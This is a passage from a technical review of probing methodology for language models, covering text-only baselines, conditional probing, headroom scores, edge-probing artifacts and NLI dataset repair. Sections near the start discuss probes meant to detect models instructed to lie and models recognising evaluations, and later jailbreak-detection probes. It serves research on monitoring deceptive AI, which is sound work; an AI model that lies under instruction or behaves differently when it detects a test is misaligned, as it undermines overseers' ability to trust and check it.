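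Hiding the system prompts from the text-only classifier doesn't hide them from the probe. Even if the probe only uses activations from the answer, the network's attention layers carry information from the prompt into those activations. To remove the prompts, she would have to run the network again on transcripts without them. But the network would then be processing a lie that was already written instead of generating one. A probe that did well would show that the network's activations distinguish false answers from true ones, which might be useful to know but isn't what she set out to test.

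The most informative items are those where the model did not follow its instruction. Suppose it answered correctly in 300 of the 1,000 cases where it was instructed to lie. A probe that detects false answers should classify these 300 as honest, while one that detects the instruction will classify them as lies.

### Deception data

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran almost this test on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One of the datasets has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples that differ only in their system prompts. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

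In 29 to 41 percent of the deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction, so it may not have lied. The 4-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.998 on the successful lies and 0.999 on the failed ones, and the largest model's scored 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt rather than successful deception, though it could also be detecting an intent to deceive. The failed lies can't distinguish between these two explanations, because a model that tries to lie and fails has the same prompt and intent as one that succeeds. Testing the probe on deceptive prompts that share no wording with the old ones would help.

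Kumar also reports a TF-IDF baseline. Subtracting the reported gaps from the probe scores puts it between 0.48 and 0.56. It can't have included the system prompts, or it would have scored close to 1. The gap between probe and baseline grows with model size because the baseline falls, to slightly below chance for the two largest models, while the probe scores barely change. The growing gap is therefore weak evidence for Kumar's interpretation, that larger models encode deception in ways more distinct from the surface text. With the system prompts included, there would be practically no gap. Kumar balanced the data splits by label, which doesn't by itself keep the two versions of a question together, so the dip below chance could have the same cause as in the invented audit.

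Some researchers remove the wording difference by making the answers identical. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trains probes on factual statements inserted as the model's response, with each statement appearing once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one. An answer-only classifier would score exactly 50 percent on this training data, and a prompt-only classifier would score 100 percent. The probe can therefore only learn how the prompt affects the activations.

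Natarajan and colleagues tested their probes on separate deception datasets, where the model wrote its own responses, so their results don't depend on the training data being clean. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of factual statements. They interpret this as evidence that the probes capture the intent to deceive, but one would expect the same result if the probes had learned the particular prompts. With the default prompts, the probe scored only 0.374 on one test set, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

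They also trained probes directly on each test set, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Scores that high are a good reason to run text-only baselines on the test sets as well.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were more than 90 percent accurate, while those on the smallest models were close to chance. For comparison, the paper also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini classify the arguments from their text. Prompted judges can miss cues specific to the dataset, so they don't replace a trained baseline.

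The comparison between model sizes also needs a trained baseline, because each model wrote its own arguments. Boxo and colleagues report that 66.5 percent of the smallest model's responses counted as deceptive, and 79.2 percent of the largest model's. Some of the probes' improvement may come from cleaner labels or more distinctive text. A text-only baseline for each model would show whether the arguments became easier to tell apart.

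### Templates and tests

Several groups have used probes to check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. Test questions often come in a recognizable format, such as multiple choice, so the template needs its own baseline. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These rules are worth including but would miss most differences in layout and wording.

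*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the effect of the template by rewriting ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark. A standard probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting prompts, like editing premises in NLI, directly tests what a classifier relies on. Training a baseline on the template alone takes less work, though, and researchers could have used one to spot the risk before computing any activations.

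A probe can also do much better than its text-only baseline. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and several simple text classifiers on the same synthetic conversations to recognize high-stakes ones. The best text classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Word counts often transfer badly to text from a new source, so the synthetic conversations could still contain strong word cues. But such cues would not explain the probe's performance on the evaluation datasets.

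### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Many probes are meant to show that a model's activations encode whether it can answer a question correctly. Researchers label each question by whether the model answered it correctly, then train a probe on the activations from just before the answer. The obvious partial input for such a dataset is the question.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly without using LLaMA. They turned each question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the vectors. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

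The question alone can reveal a lot about whether a model's answer will be marked correct, for several reasons. A model may be good at science and bad at history, in which case the topic is a clue. Even a model that knows nothing gets about half of all yes/no questions right. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong.

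The topic matters most in ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, where the question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on LLaMA's activations scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that the training and test questions covered different topics, the question-only score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe's lead therefore grew from about 6 points to 13. Some of the fall in both scores may come from less relevant training data.

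Seo and colleagues call the use of such information "benchmark hacking", which is a little harsh. A system that warns users about unreliable answers could reasonably take into account that a model is bad at history. This is a problem only when somebody presents the score as evidence that the model monitors its own knowledge.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used four text baselines, each tested on the same folds as the probe. The first counts the words in the question, and the second uses a few numerical features of the text. The third adds the question's subject area, and the fourth also adds the expected difficulty, which the author assigned when building the dataset. The fourth is deliberately hard for the probe to beat, since Qwen3-1.7B got 62 percent of the easiest category right and 20 percent of the hardest.

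On that model, the correctness probe beat the strongest baseline by 2.4 points, less than the typical variation between folds. A probe that separated refusals from wrong answers led by 7.4 points. All the refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year, so comparing this probe with the majority baseline alone would have been misleading.

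The results also differ between models. On Llama 3.2 3B, the correctness probe beat the strongest text baseline by 21 to 25 points on samples from two other question sets. Every model gets different questions right, so the labels change with the model and the researcher has to rerun the text baselines for each one.

If the probe uses activations from part of the answer, the baseline needs the same part. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer. It first excludes answers that had already stated a conclusion by then, since a classifier could check those without using the model's internal state. On the remaining 412 answers, the activations scored 0.758 and TF-IDF scored 0.641. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the 95 percent interval for the difference is wide, from 0.03 to 0.21. The paper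 also concludes that, across questions, the activations don't beat every classifier that uses the visible text, although they would have looked clearly better if TF-IDF had been the only baseline.

### Seventeen grammar datasets

Edge-probing tests are among the best-known probing datasets. A researcher runs a sentence through a frozen encoder, averages the vectors for one or two marked spans of words, and trains a probe to predict a label such as the part of speech. The probe doesn't get the rest of the sentence. In "The Met is closing soon", a reader can tell from "the" and "is" that "Met" is a noun and not the past tense of "meet". If the probe labels "Met" correctly from its vector alone, the encoder has presumably included some of the context in that vector.

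This reasoning fails if the word alone is enough to predict the label. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 datasets covering ten tasks. Their partial-input baseline was a lookup table that used only the marked span, without its sentence. They counted a test item as solved if the same span occurred in training with only one label. By their count, the lookup table solves 98 percent of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and 87 percent of the named-entity items in CoNLL-2003. On SemEval, where the task is to identify how two nouns in a sentence are related, it solves only 3 percent.

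The 98 percent seems too high for that definition, because common words such as "that" can be several parts of speech and make up much of any text. The paper also reports a lookup based on how often each span had each label, which should solve everything the stricter one does but scores 65 percent on the same data. The 98 percent may also count words that had the right label only some of the time in training, which would make it an upper limit on what memorization can solve. Even so, the training and test sets clearly overlap a lot.

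Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that the lookup solves and tested the probes on the rest. They compared pretrained encoders with random encoders, which have the same architecture but untrained weights. The table shows their results for BERT with a small neural network as the probe. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the reported accuracies on the remaining items and the reported percentage drops.

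| Dataset | Solved by lookup (%) | Pretrained, all items (%) | Pretrained, remaining items (%) | Random, all items (%) | Random, remaining items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, parts of speech | 98 | 97 | 83 | 80 | 28 |
| CoNLL-2003, named entities | 87 | 97 | 87 | 85 | 57 |
| CoNLL-2000, phrase types | 90 | 95 | 85 | 74 | 50 |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are linked | 68 | 90 | 87 | 82 | 80 |
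| SemEval, relations | 3 | 66 | 65 | 26 | 26 |

On the OntoNotes items, the pretrained encoder's lead grew from 17 points to 55. Random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. In four of the other six, the lookup had solved relatively few items, so removing them changed little. The Penn Treebank dataset in the table is an exception, because the lookup solved two thirds of it but neither encoder lost much.

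Class imbalance can hide how much more accuracy random encoders lose than pretrained ones when memorizable items are removed. In OntoNotes' coreference data, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, 78 percent of the test pairs are labeled "no". Removing the memorizable items raised the accuracy of linear probes on both kinds of encoder. After Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the labels, the random encoders again lost more accuracy than the pretrained ones.

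### What a random encoder can show

Comparisons with random encoders had been one of the main reasons to distrust probes. According to Ray Choudhury and Kalra, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that pretrained and random encoders often score about the same, and Voita and Titov found in 2020 that the difference was not significant on four of seven datasets. If an encoder that has learned nothing does as well as a trained one, the probe seems to have learned the task by itself.

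A random encoder still gives the same word similar vectors in different sentences, so a probe can memorize which label goes with each word. When most of the test words occurred in training, memorization is enough for a high score, and a pretrained encoder can score only slightly higher. The similar scores in the earlier comparisons may therefore reflect the datasets more than the encoders. On SemEval, where memorization hardly helps, the pretrained encoder scored 39 points higher than the random one before any items were removed.

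Voita and Titov had responded to the problem by changing the probe to measure how compactly it can encode the labels using the activations, which favours representations that make the task easy to learn. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that this change may be unnecessary on large datasets, since plain accuracy distinguishes the encoders once the memorizable items are removed.

The filtered results have their own bias, though. If a random encoder mainly helps the probe memorize words, then removing the items that memorization solves will remove most of the items the probe gets right with that encoder. Hard subsets in NLI have a similar problem. The results show that pretrained encoders are better on items a lookup can't solve, but the size of their lead partly reflects how the items were chosen.

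The lead also doesn't prove that the encoder used the context. Pretraining gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe could recognize an unfamiliar surname because its vector resembles those of other surnames. Static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, would be a better comparison. They contain the information pretraining can provide about a word in isolation, so any further advantage of the full encoder would have to come from the sentence.

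A lookup table can also miss easy cues. Exact spans seldom recur in SPR, the semantic-role dataset whose NLI form was largely predictable from hypotheses alone, so a lookup table solves only 5 and 7 percent of its two versions. Random encoders still reached F1 scores of about 64 and 72 percent on the remaining examples.

A random encoder can't replace the text-only baselines either. In the invented audit, the system prompt completely determines the label, so a prompt-only classifier would score 100 percent. But the prompt comes well before the last token of the answer, and an untrained network might carry very little information that far. A trained network would carry a good deal, because writing the answer depends on the instruction. The random encoder would therefore score poorly while the probe scored 97 percent, and the gap would look like strong evidence that training taught the network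 to represent lying.

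## Comparing a probe's score with what the text alone predicts

Suppose a probe gets 85 percent of the test items right and a text-only baseline gets 75 percent. The activations may add more than this ten-point difference if the probe and the baseline get different items right. The significance of the difference also depends on how much improvement was possible. Ten points is most of the possible improvement if a perfect reader of the full text could reach only 87 percent, but less than half if such a reader could reach 100 percent.

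Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's ignores whether the two are right about different items and how many points the baseline leaves to gain. Conditional probing accounts for the first, and a score based on headroom accounts for the second.

### Subtraction

Let Perf(H) be the score of a probe on the activations H, and Perf(B) the score of a text-only baseline on its input B. Then

gain over the baseline = Perf(H) − Perf(B)

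The comparison subtracts a text baseline's score from the probe's score, instead of subtracting the weaker majority baseline's score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* scores all its probes this way, using the best of its four text baselines.

Picking the best of several scores biases the comparison. In that study, the probe's score is the highest from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the highest from only four classifiers. The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, so the probe would come out slightly ahead even if the activations added nothing. The paper warns against relying on leads of a couple of points or less. The bias is far too small to explain a lead like the 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B for the probe that tells refusals from wrong answers. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids the problem.

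### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also give the wrong answer even when every score is exact. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses parts of speech as an example. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a baseline given only the word's identity does well. If activations encoded the part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, a probe on them would score below the baseline, even though they contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

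Suppose that half of all words are nouns and half are verbs. For 80 percent of them, the word alone determines the label, and the other 20 percent are nouns half the time. The baseline gets the 80 percent right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so it scores 90 percent. The probe gets the ambiguous 20 percent right and guesses correctly on half of the others, so it scores 60 percent. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives −30 points. But a classifier given both the word and the activations would get every label right, so the activations add 10 points to the baseline's score.

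Conditional probing measures those 10 points. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline input joined to the activations, and another on the baseline input joined to zeros:

conditional gain = Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same size, and a probe trained on B alone would also do.

Hewitt and colleagues express this gain as a quantity of information. Ordinary mutual information is no use here, because activations never contain more of it than the text does. It also takes no account of effort. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. They therefore build on a definition of usable information by Xu and colleagues from 2020, which counts only what a chosen family V of classifiers can extract. V might be all linear classifiers, for example.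 If Y is the property and R is the classifier's input, then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(Y | R) that any classifier f in V can reach

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f(Y | R) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for classifiers with no input. The usable information that activations add to a baseline is

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

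This is the conditional gain when the score is the average log probability of the correct label.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. For example, a network that decrypts a document makes the document's topic usable to a linear classifier. So a conditional gain doesn't always mean that the activations contain information the baseline's input lacks. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two words occurs in a text. A linear classifier on word counts can't learn this rule, but a linear probe could score 100 percent if the network had already computed the answer. The probe's advantage would come from the network's computation, but a slightly more flexible text-only classifier could do the same computation. Researchers should therefore try a nonlinear baseline before claiming that a network represents something deeper than word choice.

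Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on two language encoders, ELMo and RoBERTa. Their baseline was each network's input embedding, a vector that is the same for a given word in every sentence. On ELMo, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, which suggests that the second layer had lost some of it. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the embedding already supplied. In RoBERTa, subtraction showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers, while conditional probing showed that the part not available from the embedding lasted much longer. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

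For a text-only baseline, B could be, for example, the word counts of each text. Combining thousands of word counts with thousands of activations can cause overfitting on a small dataset, and the combined probe may then do slightly worse than the probe trained on word counts alone. A small negative conditional gain is usually a sign of this overfitting, since a well-trained probe could have ignored the activations.

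### Headroom

If a text-only baseline scores 95 percent, no probe can beat it by more than 5 points, however good the network's representation is. Garg deals with this by placing the probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple inputs, O, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, I. For a numeric property T scored by R²,

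floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once O is known, and E is the average over the data. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalized score is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. It is negative if the probe does worse than the simple inputs. For categorical properties, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

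Garg's results for scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, show why the raw score can mislead. The probes predicted a statistical property of each gene, and the simple input was how thoroughly each cell had been sequenced. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors, which are the scores from the simple input alone, were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97. The probe therefore covered 57 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling on the first dataset and 52 percent on the second. Subtracting the floor from the probe's score would favour the second dataset, 0.44 to 0.21.

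U and the conditional gain measure slightly different things, because U still treats the probe and the baseline as separate predictors. Garg shows that, with the best possible predictors, U can understate but not overstate what the activations add to the simple inputs. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom accounts for both problems.

### Two ways for headroom to vanish

When there is little headroom over the text baseline, even a perfect representation can't beat it by much. Garg proves that this can happen in two ways and illustrates them with meta-analysis, which statistically combines several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimated effect and a sampling variance, σ², which reflects measurement error. The true effect also varies between studies, with an unknown variance τ², called the heterogeneity. A good estimate of the overall effect weights each study by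 1/(σ² + τ²).

Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight. The baseline used only the list of sampling variances. To predict the total weight better than is possible from the variances alone, a model has to infer the heterogeneity from the spread of the reported effects.

The headroom shrinks if the property hardly depends on the hidden quantity. When the sampling variances are much larger than the heterogeneity, the total weight is nearly the same whatever the heterogeneity is, and the simple input is enough to predict it. The floor then rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If Z is the hidden quantity and L(O) is the most that T can change per unit of Z, then

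headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

The headroom also shrinks if the input says little about the hidden quantity. When the reported effects are very noisy, nobody can tell how much of their scatter comes from heterogeneity, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg calls this weak identification. If X is the rest of the input, M is the most that T can vary with Z, and I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information between X and Z once O is known, then

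headroom ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Garg tested the largest transformer on data like its training data, then on data in which sampling variance dominated. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data were less informative, mainly through weak identification. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78 percent of the headroom between them before the change and 82 percent after it. Taken alone, the drop in R² could be mistaken for a sign that the representation works only on familiar data. The conditional gain would have been misleading too, because it fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear classifiers throughout, roughly in proportion to the headroom.

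A probe may score lower on a new kind of text because the property is harder for anyone to predict from those texts. Researchers should check for this before taking the lower score as a sign that the probe doesn't generalize, as they often do.

### Four published claims

Calculating a floor requires only a probing study's texts, labels and data splits, so Garg could do it for published probes without the original networks. For each study, Garg fitted linear and nonlinear classifiers to a simple description of the input, chose the best on validation data and tested it once. The table shows the main results, with R² for places and accuracy for the rest.

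| Property | Simple input | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world places | Character sequences in the name | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Coordinates, US places | Character sequences in the name | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Coordinates, New York City places | Character sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello board, black or white (linear probe) | Who played on each square, without flips | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
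| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear probe) | Who played on each square, without flips | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | Words and character sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, gender, education and status | Words and character sequences | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Unstable |

### Places

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents where places are. They gave the model place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates. The ranges in the table run from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one.

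Garg's simple input was a count of each two- to four-character sequence in the name. Spelling predicts location well, presumably because it reflects the local language. Some US names also include the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still recovered 63 to 77 percent of the headroom for world and US places, so spelling can't account for their scores.

Within New York City, the larger model's score of 0.36 falls inside the floor's 95 percent confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's score is below it. Because the largest model did best, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city. Garg points out that a larger model may instead make better use of clues in the names, many of which contain a borough or a number that helps to place them.

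The smaller model's activations could contain information about location that the spelling lacks and still produce this score if they have lost some of the spelling, as in the part-of-speech example. Conditional probing would test this, but Garg used it only on the meta-analysis and Othello data.

### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves and reported that probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations. To compute the colour of a square, the network would have to track the flips.

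Garg's simple input ignores flips. It records whether anyone has played on a square, who did and how long ago, along with the square's position and the move number. This was enough to correctly classify 80 percent of squares as black, white or empty, compared with 46 percent by chance. Garg's linear probe got 74 percent right, and Li and colleagues had reported 76 to 79 percent for theirs, so both scored lower than the simple input.

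In 2023 Nanda and colleagues labelled the discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move. With those labels, Garg's linear probe got 99 percent right against a floor of 81 percent. The network therefore tracks the flips, and the earlier low score came from labelling the discs black and white. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute even if the network represents both clearly. A nonlinear probe got 89 percent right with the black and white labels, for a U of 0.45.

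The value of U also depends heavily on the floor. If the simple input is only the move number and the square's position, the floor for black and white drops to 0.62, and the same linear probe has a U of 0.33 instead of −0.30. The type of classifier matters too. Garg's floor of 0.80 came from a nonlinear classifier, while the probe was linear. The next table gives a fairer comparison of all three methods, using the same data and only linear classifiers. The subtraction row is the probe's accuracy minus the floor. The conditional gain uses a baseline that Garg fitted separately, and that baseline's accuracy is about half a point above the floor.

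| Linear classifiers only | Black or white | Mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Subtraction | −0.017 | 0.183 |
| Conditional gain | −0.001 | 0.180 |
| U | −0.07 | 0.93 |

All three methods show that the activations add nothing a linear probe can use beyond who played where when the labels are black and white, but add nearly everything the flips contribute when the labels are relative. The conditional gain of about zero also rules out that the black-and-white probe was right about squares where predictions from the simple input were wrong.

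### Truth

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent true and false statements along a linear direction in their activations. Their datasets include statements about cities, translations from Spanish and comparisons between numbers.

Garg's baseline classifier used only the words and character sequences in each statement. Its accuracy was close to 50 percent, which is chance, on most of the datasets, but it reached 99 percent on "larger than" number comparisons and 97 percent on "smaller than" ones. A statement that a number in the nineties is larger than something else is usually true, and a classifier can learn that from the wording. Training and testing a probe on those datasets therefore can't show much about truth.

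The same training data is more useful when the test uses a different dataset. When Garg trained the text classifier on both kinds of number comparison and tested it on translations, it scored 49 percent, while the published probes scored 97 percent. Word cues from sentences about numbers don't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have learned something more general, though not necessarily truth. A probe that detected how plausible a sentence sounds might also transfer, and comparing it with the text classifier wouldn't reveal that.

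A floor far below chance is also informative. The text classifier trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" got every item wrong, because the same numbers go with the opposite label. The published probe on Llama-2-13B got only 7 percent right. It may have learned the same word cue, or detected which number was bigger instead of whether the statement was true. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent right, barely better than guessing. Garg doesn't calculate U in such cases, because the range between a floor set by a reversed cue and a perfect score has no useful meaning.

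### User attributes

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat can predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. They took this as evidence that the model represents the user internally. The conversations were synthetic, with language models playing users with assigned attributes.

A classifier trained on the words and character sequences did about as well as the probes. It got 98 percent right for age (the probes got 98), 92 for gender (94), 97 for education (96) and 96 for socioeconomic status (97). Using only the user's side of the conversation made almost no difference. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent for the three attributes with enough data. So it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes each kind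 of user.

U isn't useful here because there is so little room to improve on the floor. For education, the probe's accuracy was only about one percentage point below the floor, but U was −0.24. Comparing the probe's accuracy directly with the floor is clearer.

A high floor doesn't refute the claim that Llama-2-Chat represents its users. The conversations were meant to reveal the attributes, so a probe could reach 97 percent accuracy whether the network represented the user in detail or only registered typical words. The Othello results are a reason not to conclude too much from a probe that scores at or below its floor, since the network did represent the flips, as a different set of labels showed.

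### How far to trust the re-analysis

Garg's paper is a recent preprint by a single author, and its figures need independent checks. Garg did repeat the New York City probe for the smaller Llama-2 model and got an R² of 0.218, close to the published 0.219, which is reassuring.

The values of U are less certain than the floors. Garg set the ceiling to 1 in all four studies. This is correct for Othello, because the moves determine the board, but it is an assumption for the others, since no one can estimate how well a perfect reader would do from the probe's training data alone. Some place names are ambiguous, for example, so the true ceiling for coordinates is probably below 1. Setting the ceiling too high makes a positive U too low. The floor may also be too low, because a better text classifier might have found more cues, and that would make U too high. Garg therefore treats the values of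 U as approximate. When the floor and the probe's score are close, as with user attributes, the comparison doesn't depend on the ceiling.

### Baselines in other recent papers

Some probing papers now report several text baselines, which helps to locate the cue. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts, and compared them with four baselines:

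- a classifier on sequences of two to four characters;
- a classifier on single words and pairs of words;
- a classifier on 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation;
- a probe on the average input embedding of the text, before the network has processed it.

All four used the same cross-validation as the probes, which kept each human text in the same fold as the AI texts based on it. The surface statistics measure differences in layout and length, and the input embeddings show how much information is available before the network combines any words.

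The word classifier separated AI texts from human ones well, as the probes did. Laubrock was studying why language models do badly when asked directly whether a text is by an AI. They often ranked AI texts as less likely to be by an AI than human ones. The word classifier's high score supports the study's argument because it shows that the information was in the text, so missing information can't explain the bad answers. The same score would weaken a claim that the networks had discovered something subtle about authorship.

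*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses a text baseline to test whether a probe is worth having. Lee and Kondor trained probes on one language model and transferred them to others, using unlabelled texts to match up the models' activations. Their baseline was a TF-IDF classifier on words and word pairs. On sentiment, the probe transferred to Qwen-3B had an AUROC of 0.966 and the baseline 0.834, which makes sense because phrases like "not bad" mislead a classifier that counts words. On jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), the baseline did better, with 0.981 against 0.932.

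They also removed every test text that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. On toxicity, the classifier fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe rose from 0.951 to 0.969. This comparison favours the probe, because the filter is based on what the classifier had learned. A second test set, with similar vocabulary in toxic and harmless texts, is fairer. The classifier scored 0.706 on it and the probe 0.852, so the probe still did better, but it had apparently relied partly on vocabulary too. For jailbreaking, the filter left no positive examples, because every jailbreak attempt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words.

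### The number of labels

A text-only baseline also depends on how many labelled examples it learns from. Lee and Kondor trained their TF-IDF classifier on different numbers of texts and measured its AUROC on the same test sets:

| Labelled texts | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
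| All | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

For toxicity, "all" means about 5,000 texts. Only 7.5 percent are toxic, so a sample of 500 has about 38 toxic examples, and the full set has about 383. A classifier that counts words can't learn to associate an insult with toxicity until the insult appears in a toxic training text. Jailbreak attempts share a small vocabulary, so 100 examples are nearly enough to learn it.

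The probe's lead depends heavily on how many labels the text classifier was trained on. The transferred toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.952, which was 28 points above the classifier trained on 25 labels but only 5 points above the one trained on all of them. Lee and Kondor stress that their probe needed no labels for the new model and still beat the text classifier trained on 500. But they trained the original probe on labelled texts, and a text's label doesn't depend on which model processes it. The text classifier should have the same labels as the original probe, so the 5-point lead is probably the fairer figure.

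Small datasets are likely to exaggerate a probe's advantage over a text baseline for the same reason. A pretrained network has already learned which words have similar meanings, so a probe can generalize from a few examples, while a word-count classifier has to learn about each word separately. Laubrock's newspaper data, for example, consist of 103 segments from only 14 articles, and a word classifier trained on so little text could easily miss cues that it would find in a larger sample.

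Researchers can check whether the baseline has too few training examples by training it on a quarter, a half and all of those available. If its score is still rising when it uses all of them, that score underestimates how well the text alone predicts the label, and the probe's lead is overstated. The toxicity baseline gained almost 7 points between 500 and 5,000 labels, so even its score of 0.904 may be an underestimate.

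## Repairing a dataset that fails and testing it again

A researcher who finds a leak can delete examples, train models differently, collect new examples or rebuild the dataset, roughly in order of increasing effort. Any of these repairs can leave part of the cue in place or create a new one.

### Deleting the easy examples

The simplest repair is to delete every example that the partial-input baseline gets right. Gururangan and colleagues considered this for NLI data, but their initial experiments suggested it wouldn't be straightforward. One problem is that deleting all the contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a new cue.

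Liu and colleagues report that 82.7 percent of SNLI hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions. The table applies that figure to 1,000 such hypotheses, and the split between the other two labels is invented.

| Hypotheses containing "no" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Accuracy of the best single guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 73 | 100 | 827 | 83 |
| After deleting the contradictions | 73 | 100 | 0 | 58 |
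| After balancing the labels | 73 | 73 | 73 | 33 |

Deleting the contradictions lowers the accuracy of the best guess from 83 to 58 percent, but a model trained on the remaining examples would learn that a hypothesis containing "no" is never a contradiction. It would then get many ordinary contradictions wrong.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across the labels instead. In this example, balancing removes the cue completely and deletes 781 hypotheses rather than 827. Balancing a whole dataset is harder, because each hypothesis contains several words and balancing one word can unbalance another.

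They also warn that deleting easy examples removes real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal", which a model may then fail to learn.

### Deleting from the training set only

Liu and colleagues removed training examples containing any word or short word pattern that occurred with one label more often than a chosen threshold, then balanced the labels. They left the test set unchanged, so this can change what a model learns but doesn't repair the benchmark. For comparison, they deleted the same number of training examples at random. The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, one of their three NLI models, on SNLI. The easy and hard subsets are the strict ones based on word patterns.

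| Training data kept (%) | Deleted | All (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| 67.4 | At random | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| 67.4 | By pattern | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| 43.8 | At random | 85.9 | 97.2 | 64.2 |
| 43.8 | By pattern | 83.8 | 88.2 | 68.8 |
| 4.0 | At random | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |
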